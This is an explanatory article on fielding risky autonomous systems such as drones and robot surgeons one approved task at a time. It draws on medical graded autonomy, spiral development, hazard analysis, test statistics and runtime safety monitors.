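# Fielding risky autonomous systems in stages: approving one task, supervising it and widening its scope with field data

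## What staged fielding is and where the idea came from

Staged fielding means putting a risky autonomous system into use one approved task, or one step of scope, at a time, with each step depending on evidence from the last. "Fielding" is the military and engineering word for putting a system into real use. An autonomous system here is a machine that makes decisions from what it senses, with no operator making them for it, such as a driverless truck or a surgical robot that plans its own operations. The method suits systems too dangerous to test fully beforehand and too hard to simulate credibly. An authority approves the least risky useful task the system can do, and people watch it work. Meanwhile, the system logs its decisions, including those it would have made in riskier work, and the authority uses the logs to decide whether to allow more.

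The idea has roots in the training of doctors and in 1980s software engineering. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) combined the two for autonomous machines. They wrote for military testers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit corporation that runs research centres for the US government.

### The systems that resist ordinary testing

Porter and colleagues had in mind a class of systems they called "Varied, Safety Critical, Autonomous Robotic Intelligences", or Vari-SCARI. Such a system performs many different tasks that require different skills, and its failures carry a high risk of real harm to people. Simulation would not provide enough assurance about it, and it has not yet shown enough in the real world for anyone to trust it around humans.

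Vari-SCARI systems are hard to assess because of how their properties combine. Testers can test a machine with one task much more thoroughly than one with twenty. If failures do little harm, they can run the machine and count them. A good simulator would let them count serious failures without hurting anybody, and a long record of real use could make up for gaps in the tests. A Vari-SCARI system allows none of this. A record of real use is also hard to build, because nobody will permit real use without evidence, and much of the evidence comes only from real use.

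The IDA team's example is a robot that fully replaces a neurosurgeon. It would have to diagnose the patient, plan the surgery and carry it out, and an error at any of these points could be grave. Human brains are broadly alike but differ in structure, blood vessels and functional layout, and the same disease can look very different in two patients. A simulator would also need extremely accurate physics, since millimetres matter. Even with better physics, testers could not confirm that the simulator represents reality well enough unless they knew which features of reality drive the system's decisions. Porter and colleagues still argued against abandoning such machines. Hospitals could copy a robot surgeon's skills quickly, whereas they must train and certify every new human surgeon individually.

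### The medical resident

Hospitals face much the same problem with human neurosurgeons, and they handle it with a practice called graded autonomy. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) starts with lower-risk work while an experienced supervisor stands ready to step in. The supervisor keeps the riskier work but may ask what the resident would do. As the resident shows competence, the supervisor watches the easy work less and lets the resident attempt harder work under close supervision. Porter and colleagues recommended that testers adopt this practice "more or less wholesale".

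Research on medical training shows more clearly how fine-grained the practice is. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* uses the case of a senior student who takes the history of a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might sit in on the interview or just hear the student's summary afterwards, but has to reconsider if the patient is a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain. The student and the skill are the same, so the supervisor's trust must also depend on the situation. The same article adds that supervisors often make such decisions implicitly and often let the clinic's needs guide them. An authority that approves a machine has to make its decisions more explicit.

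Graded responsibility does not always end in independence. *Barriers to achieving graduated responsibility* covers residents in pathology, the specialty that examines tissue and other samples. At more than half of the training programmes, residents reached a light form of supervision, called oversight, on 14 of 20 tasks in anatomic pathology. Almost all programmes reported oversight for drafting diagnoses, but none reported it for signing out and issuing a report or for signing a final autopsy report. Many said they do not let trainees do those activities at all. An autonomous system might likewise never be approved for some of its tasks.

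In *Graded autonomy in medical education*, the article the IDA team relied on, Halpern and Detsky (2014) describe the model's gradual loss in medicine as US regulators changed the rules on residents' working hours and supervision.

A larger difficulty is that testers cannot assume a machine has the general abilities they take for granted in a person. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019) made this point in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, an earlier IDA briefing. Anyone who has reached 18 can presumably walk on sand, snow and asphalt, because that person has a general method of walking, but testers need evidence that a machine does. Good performance on an easy task is therefore much weaker evidence of a machine's general judgement than of a resident's. This makes the supervisor's question, "what would you have done?", far more important than it is in a hospital. To answer it,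 the machine needs built-in recording, which is equipment that logs its inputs and decisions and sends them to evaluators. A shadow decision is one that the machine records in a real situation but is not allowed to carry out.

A medical resident learns on the job, so last year's record describes a somewhat different doctor. An autonomous system is easier to judge in this respect because, as Porter and colleagues noted, testers can freeze its decision-making software and then evaluate its choices.

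### The loop

The IDA report illustrates the procedure with a hypothetical autonomous fighter aircraft that can fly several kinds of mission. The procedure can be separated into the following steps.

1. **Divide.** Developers and testers split the whole capability into tasks. A task is a part that they can describe, test, approve and withdraw separately. For the fighter, reconnaissance is one task and electronic attack on enemy equipment is another.
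2. **Approve.** Testers formally test the operationally useful task that carries the lowest risk, and the authority approves the aircraft for that task only. Here it is reconnaissance.
3. **Supervise.** The aircraft flies reconnaissance in exercises or real operations, while a human oversees it as closely as the approval requires.
4. **Record.** On those flights the aircraft also works out when it would have made an electronic attack, and against what, and logs the answer together with the circumstances.
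5. **Judge.** Evaluators go through the logs much as a senior doctor weighs a resident's hypothetical answers. They ask whether the aircraft is competent enough to try the riskier task under supervision.
6. **Widen or narrow.** If it is, the authority approves electronic attack, at first on condition that a human approves each engagement. If the logs are poor, the authority can hold the approval where it is, tighten the supervision or withdraw a task. The loop then starts again from the new position.

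In staged fielding, an authority can change the risk of the task, the level of supervision and the extent of operation separately.

The supervision level is how closely a human oversees a task. At the strictest level, the human approves each action before the system takes it. At a looser level, the human watches and can intervene. At the loosest, the human is not involved during operation, although someone will still have given the system its orders. Each task on a machine has its own level. In the IDA example, electronic attack begins at the strictest level, but the same aircraft could by then be flying reconnaissance with less oversight.

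Loosening supervision requires its own evidence. Porter and colleagues observed that a test in which a human intervenes cannot show what the system would do unattended, and that a test with no human cannot show whether an operator would manage to intervene. They also objected that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons divided "autonomous" from "semi-autonomous" systems by their degree of human supervision. They argued that testers cannot know the right degree in advance, because it depends on how far the system deserves trust under different conditions, which the tests are meant to establish. In staged fielding, the authority therefore revises the level of supervision on each pass through the loop.

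Extent of operation covers how many machines run, for how long, and in what operating domain. The operating domain is the set of places, conditions and situations in which the authority has approved a task, including how often each situation occurs. So a delivery robot that meets one child a month is in a different domain from one that meets a hundred a day, even if both may encounter the same kinds of things. The authority can widen the domain without changing the task or the supervision.

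### Capabilities that exist and capabilities still to come

Porter and colleagues named their proposal graded autonomy with limited capability fielding, or GALCF. They distinguished it from incremental capability fielding, in which users also first receive a system that does only part of what they eventually want. In GALCF, the next capability already exists in production-representative form and lacks only approval, whereas in incremental capability fielding, developers typically build it while the first release is in service.

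If a fighter's electronic attack software is still being designed, its reconnaissance flights can show developers what conditions that software will face and whether the airframe and sensors hold up, but they cannot record what the fighter would have attacked. GALCF does provide these shadow decisions, but it requires developing the dangerous capabilities before anyone knows whether an authority will ever approve them.

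GALCF began as a proposal argued from analogy, using a hypothetical fighter as its example. Parts of the approach have since entered official guidance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for iterative evaluation as capabilities grow. Its recommended methods include "task-based certification" and "cognitive instrumentation", the IDA team's term for built-in recording of a system's internal states.

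### Boehm's spiral

Porter and colleagues wrote that a system would "spiral upward" through riskier tasks, a term with a long history in software. Barry Boehm, an engineer at the defence contractor TRW, gave the spiral its standard form in the 1980s. The usual method at the time was the waterfall model, in which a team completes the requirements, design and code largely in sequence. In *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, Boehm (1988) proposed ordering the work by risk instead.

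The team begins each cycle of the spiral by setting out the objectives for some part of the product, the alternative ways of achieving them and the constraints. It evaluates the alternatives and looks for uncertainties that could make the project fail. It then tries to resolve those uncertainties by the cheapest means, such as a prototype, simulation or user survey. The remaining risks determine the next step. The team builds another prototype if nobody knows what interface the users need, but it may follow the ordinary waterfall process if the main worry is control of budget and schedule. Each cycle ends with a review, where the main people and organisations concerned either commit to the next phase or stop.

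*Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000) gives an example of what the method can save. In the early 1980s, TRW and a government customer wrote into a contract that an information system for more than a thousand users must respond in under one second. After about 2,000 pages of requirements had been written, the architects found that meeting this limit would take more than 25 linked minicomputers and cost nearly $100 million. The parties only then built a prototype, which showed that a four-second response would satisfy users 90 percent of the time. A system with that response time would cost $30 million.

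By then Boehm was also trying to correct misreadings of his diagram. One was that a spiral is just a sequence of waterfall increments. A project that delivers in instalments is not following the spiral model if the team fixed the contents of every instalment at the start, based on untested assumptions.

Spiral development and GALCF both use repeated cycles and reviews, but they order the work by different kinds of risk. For Boehm, a risk is anything that could make the project miss its goals, and the team should address the largest risks early. In GALCF, the risk is harm to people, and the least harmful task comes first. The two approaches are compatible as long as evaluators use shadow decisions to study the dangerous tasks from the beginning, while the system carries out only the safe one. Otherwise, the programme drifts towards a failure that Boehm described in 1988, in which an inexperienced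 team works out the well-understood parts in great detail, leaves the hard parts vague and has an "illusion of progress". He admitted that his model relies heavily on people's skill in identifying risks, and staged fielding does too.

### The Pentagon's version

US defence procurement adopted spiral development at the start of the 2000s. According to Sylvester and Ferrara (2003), in *Conflict and Ambiguity*, the Secretary of Defense announced in October 2000 that "evolutionary acquisition", the delivery of weapons in successive versions, would become the preferred approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Evolutionary Acquisition and Spiral Development in DOD Programs* (2006) dates the adoption of evolutionary acquisition with spiral development to 2001. A first version might meet 50 to 60 percent of the requirement, and field experience would shape later versions until one met all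 of it.

Boehm's criterion for spiral development was risk, but the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Defense Acquisition System* (2003) calls development "spiral" if the final requirements are unknown when the programme starts and "incremental" if they are known and met over time. Pete Aldridge, then the department's top acquisition official, conceded in a memorandum reported by Inside Defense that "there has been some confusion" about the terms. The department later dropped "spiral development" from evolutionary acquisition because of this confusion, according to *Evolutionary Acquisitions*, an AcqNotes reference page on defence procurement.

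Congress's own definition of spiral development came closer to staged fielding. *Defense Acquisitions* (2003), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, reproduces the definition, which required a programme to proceed in discrete phases, each producing prototypes fit for field use, and to meet measurable exit criteria before moving into acquisition. That rule governed what to develop and buy, whereas GALCF applies the same kind of gate to what a finished machine may do.

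### All-at-once fielding

The alternative to all of these is all-at-once fielding, in which testers measure the complete system against all its requirements and an authority then approves it for everything in one decision. The Pentagon's earlier procurement method, "single step to full capability", worked this way. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon first defined a specific performance requirement and then worked towards a design that would meet 100 percent of it on first deployment, which usually took more than ten years for a complex weapon such as an aircraft or ship. The Pentagon still allowed a single step in 2003 for purchases such as common supply items and off-the-shelf products. All-at-once fielding can include intermediate reviews, and the single-step method had many of the same milestones as its successor. But those reviews govern development, and no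 one relies on the system for real work until the final decision. For the robot neurosurgeon, testers would have to establish that it can diagnose, plan and operate before any hospital used it for any of these tasks.

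## Dividing a capability into tasks and choosing the first one

Developers and testers have to decide where one task ends and the next begins. A division is useful only if an authority can approve one task and still forbid the others. The division therefore depends on both what users want from the machine and what engineers can stop it from doing.

### Describing a task

In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense advises programmes to involve testers from the requirements stage onward. The requirements should define the decisions the machine must make, what it needs to know to make them, how they will be judged and the conditions in which it will make them. The same four items can describe a single task. On a reconnaissance task, the hypothetical fighter's decisions include which route to fly, what to photograph and when to turn back. It needs to know its position, how much fuel it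 has and which airspace to avoid. Evaluators could judge it by how much of the assigned area it covers and how often it misidentifies objects, in a named region and stated weather.

A task cuts across a machine's components, and two tasks on one machine will usually share some of them. A target detector, for example, is not by itself a task that a commander can use. Porter and colleagues distinguished three kinds of decision in an autonomous system: setting goals or constraints, defining the current situation and choosing the next action. Reconnaissance involves all three, and so does electronic attack. Engineers may still find it more natural to divide the machine by component, and for testing they often should. The guidebook recommends starting with isolated parts, such as a target detector and the camera that feeds it, then moving to assemblies and finally to the whole platform, because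 an autonomous system can interact with the world in too many ways for anyone to test them all.

Dividing tasks by the machine's physical actions often gives a clearer boundary. Reconnaissance needs flight controls, sensors and a data link, but not the transmitter that jams enemy equipment. If engineers can lock that transmitter, the authority can approve reconnaissance without relying on the attack software to stay inactive.

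### Severity, probability and control

Once the team has a list of tasks, it has to rank them by risk. American military programmes commonly use the matrix in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred to it in a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026. For each hazard, an assessor judges how bad the resulting mishap (the harmful event) could be and how likely it is, then reads the level of risk off the matrix. The figures below are the standard's own examples.

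| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in 1,000,000) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

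A mishap is catastrophic if, for example, it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. Tasks are hard to rank by severity on this scale, because almost anything a large aircraft does could end in a fatal crash. Reconnaissance and electronic attack would both be rated catastrophic. The team can separate them by listing only the hazards that each task adds to those of flying, but some tasks will still tie, and their order then depends on the probability of a mishap.

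The Department of Defense acknowledged in the same standard that the probability of a single software function failing is hard to determine and cannot be estimated from historical data. The problem is worse for learned software such as a neural network, which gets its behaviour from training on examples. Engineers can estimate how often a bearing fails by watching many similar bearings wear out, but how often a neural network fails depends on how often its operating domain presents inputs that it handles badly, and retraining can change which inputs those are.

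To be 95 percent confident that a mishap happens on fewer than one flight in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 independent flights without one. For a rate below one in a million, they need about three million. A programme choosing its first task has far fewer flights than this, so a rating of "remote" in the matrix may be little more than an opinion.

For software, the standard partly remedies this by replacing probability with control. The assessor combines the severity of the mishap with how much authority the software has over the hazardous equipment. The highest category covers software that controls the equipment with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention. A lower one covers software whose commands someone or something else must complete, with independent safeguards against each hazard. The resulting index determines how thoroughly the programme must analyse and test the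 software, but doesn't estimate how often the software will fail.

This suits staged fielding well, because an authority knows how much control it is granting even when it does not know the failure rate. Requiring a human to approve each attack can move the software into the lower category. For a catastrophic hazard, however, this changes the index only from 1 to 2. The main difference is that the programme no longer has to analyse the code, although it must still analyse the requirements, architecture and design. Omitting the code analysis loses little with a neural network, because reading the code reveals little about what the network has learned.

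MIL-STD-882E defines "event risk" as the risk of a hazard for a specified hardware and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test or a fielding. This definition fits a staged approval, because if a team ranks its tasks by event risk, each ranking applies to one software version and one planned use, and the team has to review it when either changes.

### Finding hazards without a failure rate

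System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way of finding hazards that requires no probabilities. It treats safety as a control problem, so it can reveal dangers in a system whose parts all work as designed. The STPA guidebook sets out four steps.

1. Analysts name the losses that matter to the people concerned, the hazardous states that could lead to them and the constraints that would prevent those states.
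2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process, with the commands going one way and the feedback coming back.
3. They take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. The controller might fail to give it, give it when it should not, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it up for too long or too short a time.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about, including what the controller believed and why.

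*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) gives an example based on the X-47B, an unmanned aircraft that can land itself on a carrier. The aircraft can be commanded to abort a landing, which is called a waveoff. This is normally safe, but not if the aircraft has too little fuel for another attempt. In the paper's scenario, the software has a rule to wave off immediately if the crosswind is too strong. It has no direct measurement of crosswind because the designers considered one redundant. Instead, it incorrectly infers the wind at the landing site from the aircraft's sideslip (the angle between its nose and the oncoming air) at altitude.

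The remote operator could force a landing, but has no reason to think this is necessary. The operator expects the aircraft to land because fuel is low, the crosswind reported from the ground is acceptable, and the aircraft does not send back its own estimate of the wind. After the waveoff, the operator may request another landing, which the software will abort again while the fuel runs down. The danger comes from the lack of a sound priority between two reasonable requirements, the crosswind rule and the need to save fuel, so it can arise without any component failing.

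A team dividing a capability into tasks can use the control diagram to see which commands each task requires. If electronic attack adds one new command, analysts can study that command and engineers can block it. But if electronic attack changes commands throughout the aircraft, the proposed boundary is poor.

### The flight-test case

Ryan Bowers, of the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and John Thomas, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied STPA to a programme that used machine-learning agents to fly the XQ-58A, a large drone. The agents first flew it in July 2023. Developers had trained them in simulation by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. The agents commanded vertical acceleration, roll rate and throttle. The aircraft and the agents came from separate development programmes.

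The test team already had several protections. The aircraft clipped each command to a permitted range and disabled the agent if speed or altitude went out of bounds. Developers had trained the agent to stay within limits and to disable itself if it exceeded them. A remote pilot could also switch the agent off at any time. Bowers and Thomas treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether everything around it could handle whatever it did.

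The limiter checked commands one by one, so it would pass an unsafe combination of inputs that were each within range. It also kept no history, so the agent could swing the controls back and forth in a growing oscillation. The team could not easily change the altitude and speed limits that disabled the agent, so nobody could test this protection without taking the aircraft to its real limits. The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, and "autonomy mode" did not always mean that the agent was flying. According to the abstract of the team's original 2023 paper, reproduced in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, confusion over who was in control could have been catastrophic. The scripted manoeuvre meant to hand the aircraft safely back to a human also introduced new risks.

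According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the analysis found a total of 50 additional safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The analysis came after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, which had missed all 50 issues or at least not dealt with them.

This is good evidence that the method can find issues that ordinary reviews miss, but it is one case. Nobody flew the programme under the old procedures to see how many of the issues would have caused harm. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and results vary widely with the expertise of the people involved, according to the guidebook, so another team might not find 50 issues. The work took only 11 days, in sessions of four, five and two days, and some of that time went on training.

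The design was already fixed, which limited what the team could do with its findings. Bowers and Thomas reported that some problems got "band-aids", and that using test procedures to cover gaps in the aircraft's own protections tended to be heavy-handed. They recommended doing the analysis during design. In staged fielding, that means doing it while the team is still deciding on the tasks and can still add a lock or a missing signal.

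### What the system must never do

In the third step of STPA, analysts identify unsafe commands, each of which has a matching constraint on the controller. Hobbs et al. (2022) applied STPA this way to a neural network that flies an unmanned wingman in formation with a crewed lead aircraft. They identified the accidents, hazards and safety constraints for a system in which a separate safety function prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside a set area.

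Fasano and Silva (2026), in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argued that programmes should write such constraints down as formal negative requirements, which state what a system shall not do under any conditions. Their Naval Postgraduate School thesis concerns unmanned submarines, which often operate beyond reliable communication, so an operator may be unable to step in. Their examples include forbidden types of target, prohibited manoeuvres near sensitive infrastructure and a ban on entering certain regions without authorisation. They complained that safety analyses often imply such limits but that programmes rarely manage them as requirements, each with a responsible person and a corresponding test.

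Negative requirements help keep tasks apart. For an aircraft approved for reconnaissance, a requirement such as "The aircraft shall not transmit a jamming signal" sets a limit that engineers can enforce and testers can check. The prohibition also stays the same when developers improve the reconnaissance software. Fasano and Silva recommended rechecking every negative requirement whenever the model or its training data change.

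Testing a prohibition is harder than testing an ability. A team can show that an aircraft is able to find vehicles by having it find some, but to test a prohibition, the team has to check that the aircraft doesn't do the forbidden thing across a wide range of conditions. Fasano and Silva proposed using varied scenarios, deliberately injected faults and stress tests. These methods can reveal violations but cannot prove that none will ever occur, so Fasano and Silva also proposed a form of runtime monitor, a separate software component that enforces the prohibitions regardless of the mission software's output. They did not build or test this component.

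Prohibitions also differ in how well they can be enforced. A lock on a transmitter works even if the aircraft has misidentified everything around it, but a rule against jamming a hospital's equipment works only if the aircraft can recognise a hospital, and that ability may be in doubt. A prohibition that holds under any conditions can also cause harm in some of them. A flat ban on waveoffs with low fuel would prevent the accident in the X-47B scenario, but it would also force the aircraft to land on a blocked deck. If a team cannot write a prohibition without a list of exceptions, the decision probably needs judgement, which counts against including it in a first task.

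### Choosing the first task

The first task has to be useful as well as low-risk. If nobody needs it, users will run it only in demonstrations, and the authority will learn little about real conditions.

To compare the risks, a team can start with the hazards from STPA and then look for others that the analysis missed. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) lists 565 questions, in 13 categories, to ask before handing a military decision to a machine. One category covers people and objects that the law protects from attack. Another covers how long a mission lasts and how far it extends, since the assumptions behind a risk assessment may stop being true during a long mission. An hour of reconnaissance over a test range and a day of it over a city should therefore have separate entries in the ranking. The questions work well as a checklist, but the authority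 still has to judge how much each answer matters.

The first task should also leave time to correct mistakes. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) includes "little chance for effective oversight to reverse errors" in its definition of a high-stakes system. An analyst can check a reconnaissance photograph before anyone acts on it, and a surgeon can review a robot's diagnosis before the operation, but nobody can put back tissue that the robot has wrongly removed.

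Enforceable limits can make even an unproven system reasonably safe to try. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that AI agents have flown in a dogfight against a human pilot. Gray, a safety pilot, told The Air Current that the team had left the aircraft's existing safety trips alone and that these protected it very well. Every flight test had a "low risk" rating, meaning that the risk was "no greater than just normally flying an F-16". This rating depended on the limits around the agents and, presumably, on the pilots aboard, rather than on the agents' reliability.

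Lastly, the task has to come up often enough to produce data, and the data have to be relevant to the next decision. Suppose a fighter flies 200 reconnaissance missions a year and sees a possible target for electronic attack on one in twenty. It will record shadow decisions about only ten such encounters a year. The authority could approve more aircraft, choose busier areas or accept a long wait. An extremely easy task also yields little useful data. The guidebook notes that testers gain little from trials when they already know the system will succeed, and the same applies to field use.

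These criteria can conflict. For example, the safest task for a fighter is to sit on the runway with its sensors on, but that would reveal almost nothing about how it flies. A sensible procedure is to discard the tasks that are useless alone or that nobody can confine, rank the rest by how much harm they add and how far people can reverse it, and choose between close candidates based on the data each is expected to produce. The result for the multi-role fighter might look like this.

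| Order | Task and supervision | Harm added to that of flying | Can people reverse it? | Enforceable limit | Evidence for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance, with a human watching | False identifications; entry into forbidden airspace | Mostly, if analysts check the images and controllers can recall the aircraft | Set flying area; attack transmitter locked | Shadow decisions on what it would have attacked |
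| 2 | Electronic attack on equipment, with human approval of each engagement | Disruption of the wrong equipment, perhaps civilian | Partly: the signal can stop, but its consequences may last | No transmission without approval | Proposals that humans accepted or refused, and their reasons |
| 3 | Electronic attack on equipment, with a human watching and able to intervene | The same, with less time to prevent it | Partly | Permitted areas, frequencies and durations | Interventions and missed errors |

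Porter and colleagues supplied the order of the first two rows. The third row follows from their advice to reduce supervision as evidence accumulates, and the other entries are illustrative. The aircraft does the same thing in the second and third rows, but they need separate approvals because the human's job is different in each.

That human job needs its own analysis. Larwood and colleagues split the work of a human and a machine into single exchanges, ask how each could fail and trace the effects. In their invented example, an AI system recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller after an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land. If the recommendation takes too long to understand, the controller may start to ignore the system or accept its advice without understanding it. An officer approving electronic attacks could do the same. The second row is safer than the third only if the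 officer has the time and information to refuse.

### Where division breaks down

Tasks that are approved separately can still share software. If the fighter uses one classifier to recognise vehicles for both reconnaissance and attack, an error in it affects both tasks. One advantage of sharing is that reconnaissance flights provide evidence about part of the attack capability. But a change that improves performance on one task can worsen it on the other. The IDA team pointed out that a new module connected directly to just one component may still affect everything downstream of that component.

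The usual precaution after a change is regression testing, which means repeating old tests to check that what used to work still does. Porter and colleagues thought the amount of retesting should depend on risk and on how fragile the system's behaviour is, but they saw "no clear path" to doing it robustly, cheaply and quickly. They suggested measuring fragility by degrading or removing whole modules in simulation and observing the effect on the rest. A team can also list the components that each task uses, so that if a fault appears in a shared component, the authority knows which approvals to reconsider.

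In GALCF, the riskier capabilities already exist, and the attack software runs during reconnaissance to record shadow decisions. It may compete for processing time or alter data that the reconnaissance software uses. Testers should therefore examine reconnaissance with the attack software active and its transmitter locked, because that is how the aircraft will fly.

Some behaviour arises only when a machine performs tasks together. An aircraft that is looking for targets and may also attack them could choose different routes from one that is only looking. Its own jamming might interfere with its sensors or its link to the operator. Separate tests of reconnaissance and attack will not reveal either effect. A machine with 20 tasks has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and nobody will test them all. It is therefore safer to treat each combination as a new task and forbid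 it until it has its own approval. The guidebook calls integration testing necessary but not sufficient, because some unintended effects may appear only in complex real environments.

Some surprises arise because designers overlooked a situation the system could meet, not because tasks interacted. Porter and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that cannot tell valid from invalid driving surfaces and takes a "shortcut" through a cornfield. Better task descriptions would help with this kind of failure, but tasks can interact unexpectedly even when each is well described.

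Finally, some capabilities are useful only as a whole. An aircraft that can take off but not land has no first task that can be approved unless a human lands it. A defensive weapon that must detect, decide and fire within a second or two leaves no time for a human to approve each shot. The team can sometimes have a person do the missing part, or find a lesser use for what remains, such as running the weapon's sensors as a warning system. It can also keep the task whole and narrow the operating domain, for example by letting a vehicle do all the driving but only on one quiet route. If none of these is possible, staged fielding has no first step, and the authority must either assess the whole capability at once or keep it out of service.

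## Approving the first task: evidence, limits and responsibility

An authority approving the first task has no field record yet, so it relies on test results, a hazard analysis such as STPA and a set of limits that should hold even if the tests missed something. It also needs access to the machine's workings. Porter and colleagues warned that testers already could not see inside several systems because companies claimed the workings were proprietary, and they recommended that the government obtain rights to the decision software and its data. The best time to ask for these rights is before the first approval, because the developer still needs that approval.

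### Task-based certification

In task-based certification, as the Department of Defense describes it in the 2025 guidebook, testers assess whether a system can perform a mission-essential task in its intended environment. This differs from conventional verification, in which they check the system against its requirements one at a time and mark each as passed or failed. A task-based certificate covers limited operations involving specific tasks, and the certifying authority can extend it as the system matures.

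Testers break the task into subtasks, build realistic scenarios that include threats and unexpected events, and choose metrics such as accuracy, time to completion and safety. They run the scenarios, adjust them or the system, and repeat. The subtasks of the hypothetical fighter's reconnaissance might include planning a route and returning when the data link fails. Only a test of the whole task would reveal that a fighter could meet separate requirements for camera range and fuel reserve and still keep photographing until it is too late to get home.

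The department lists several drawbacks. Realistic scenarios and suitable metrics take a long time to develop, and the work may need simulators, test sites and experts. Scoring is partly subjective when the task involves complex decisions. The method also assumes that the system will gain capabilities over time, which some systems never need to do.

The guidebook reasonably advises testers to let certification standards evolve with the technology, but an authority under pressure could use this advice to lower the standard to whatever its machine can do. The authority should therefore set the pass mark before it sees the results. The guidebook's section on the method also doesn't specify how much evidence a certificate requires.

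Elsewhere in the guidebook, the department suggests using human proficiency standards as a baseline but acknowledges that relevant ones may not exist. Even if they did, they would not determine how much evidence is needed, because a flying test long enough for a human pilot would be too short for a machine.

### How much a clean test record supports

Suppose a machine has the same probability *p* of failing on each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

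(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, so the record supports a claim that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100, but not a lower figure.

A machine with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 would still complete 300 trials without a failure about 5 percent of the time, and the authority accepts that risk. The test can also hold back good machines, since one with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so testers would then need roughly 475 trials, including the failed one, to support a rate of no more than 1 in 100.

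The calculation is easy to misuse. Three hundred flights over one valley in a week of clear weather are not 300 independent trials, and they provide little evidence about fog. Testers must also define a failure in advance and count every attempt. A developer whose machine fails an average of once per 100 trials has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one run without a failure by running the 300-trial test ten times, even if the changes made between runs do not help.

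Even an accurate record of 300 clean flights would not justify much use without other protection. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of a mishap, a fleet making 100 flights would have a 63 percent chance of at least one mishap. The case for a first approval therefore depends heavily on limits that reduce the harm when the machine fails, and on not relying on limited evidence for too long.

### What the approval should fix

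An approval should state eight things. The entries for the fighter are illustrative.

| Item | Reconnaissance by the fighter | What can happen if nobody fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Photograph assigned areas; never transmit a jamming signal | Users add work that nobody has tested |
| Operating domain | One military range, in daylight, with no civilian air traffic | Tests in easy conditions end up justifying use in hard ones |
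| Supervision level | One controller for each aircraft, able to recall it | One controller has to watch ten aircraft |
| Software version | One named release, with learning switched off | An update changes the behaviour but the approval stays in force |
| Amount of operation | Four aircraft and 200 flights in total | A small risk on each flight adds up across a growing fleet |
| Data to return | Sensor inputs, decisions, shadow decisions and monitor interventions | The authority has no basis for its next decision |
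| Stopping conditions | Any entry into forbidden airspace | People argue after an incident about whether it counts |
| Expiry date | Twelve months from approval | A trial becomes permanent because nobody ends it |

The expiry date means that whoever wants to continue the service must come back with the data. Without it, an authority that had doubts would have to find grounds to stop a service that people have come to rely on.

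### Runtime monitors

A written limit does little good if the machine can break it before anyone reacts. Engineers can enforce some limits with a runtime monitor, which should be simpler than the autonomous system and verified separately. The Department of Defense describes such a monitor as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy, with authority to guide the machine to a fail-safe condition. A deterministic program is much easier to test than a neural network because it always responds to the same inputs in the same way.

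The US Air Force has flown test drones with a monitor called TACE (Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments). The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed it as middleware that sits between the autonomy software, which decides where to fly, and the autopilot, which moves the controls. TACE passes commands along while the aircraft stays within its limits, such as a boundary on the map. If the aircraft breaks a limit, TACE cuts off the autonomy software and has the autopilot fly to a safe point chosen beforehand. TACE can also feed simulated aircraft and obstacles to the autonomy software during a real flight, so testers can see how a drone avoids a collision without putting anything in its way.

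A monitor like this does not depend on how the autonomy reaches its decisions, so testers can keep the monitor when they change the autonomy software. They can also test the monitor separately on the ground by feeding it thousands of artificial violations. If it caught all of 3,000 violations, the rule of three would support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, provided that real violations resemble the artificial ones.

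The monitor can still be wrong. Suppose the autonomy leaves its limits on 1 flight in 100 and the monitor misses 1 violation in 100. If the two errors are independent, a violation goes uncorrected on 1 flight in 10,000. But they may not be independent. If both programs use the same satellite navigation receiver and its position reading drifts by a kilometre, the autonomy can fly the aircraft out of bounds while the monitor calculates that it is still inside. A monitor therefore needs its own sensors for the limits that matter most.

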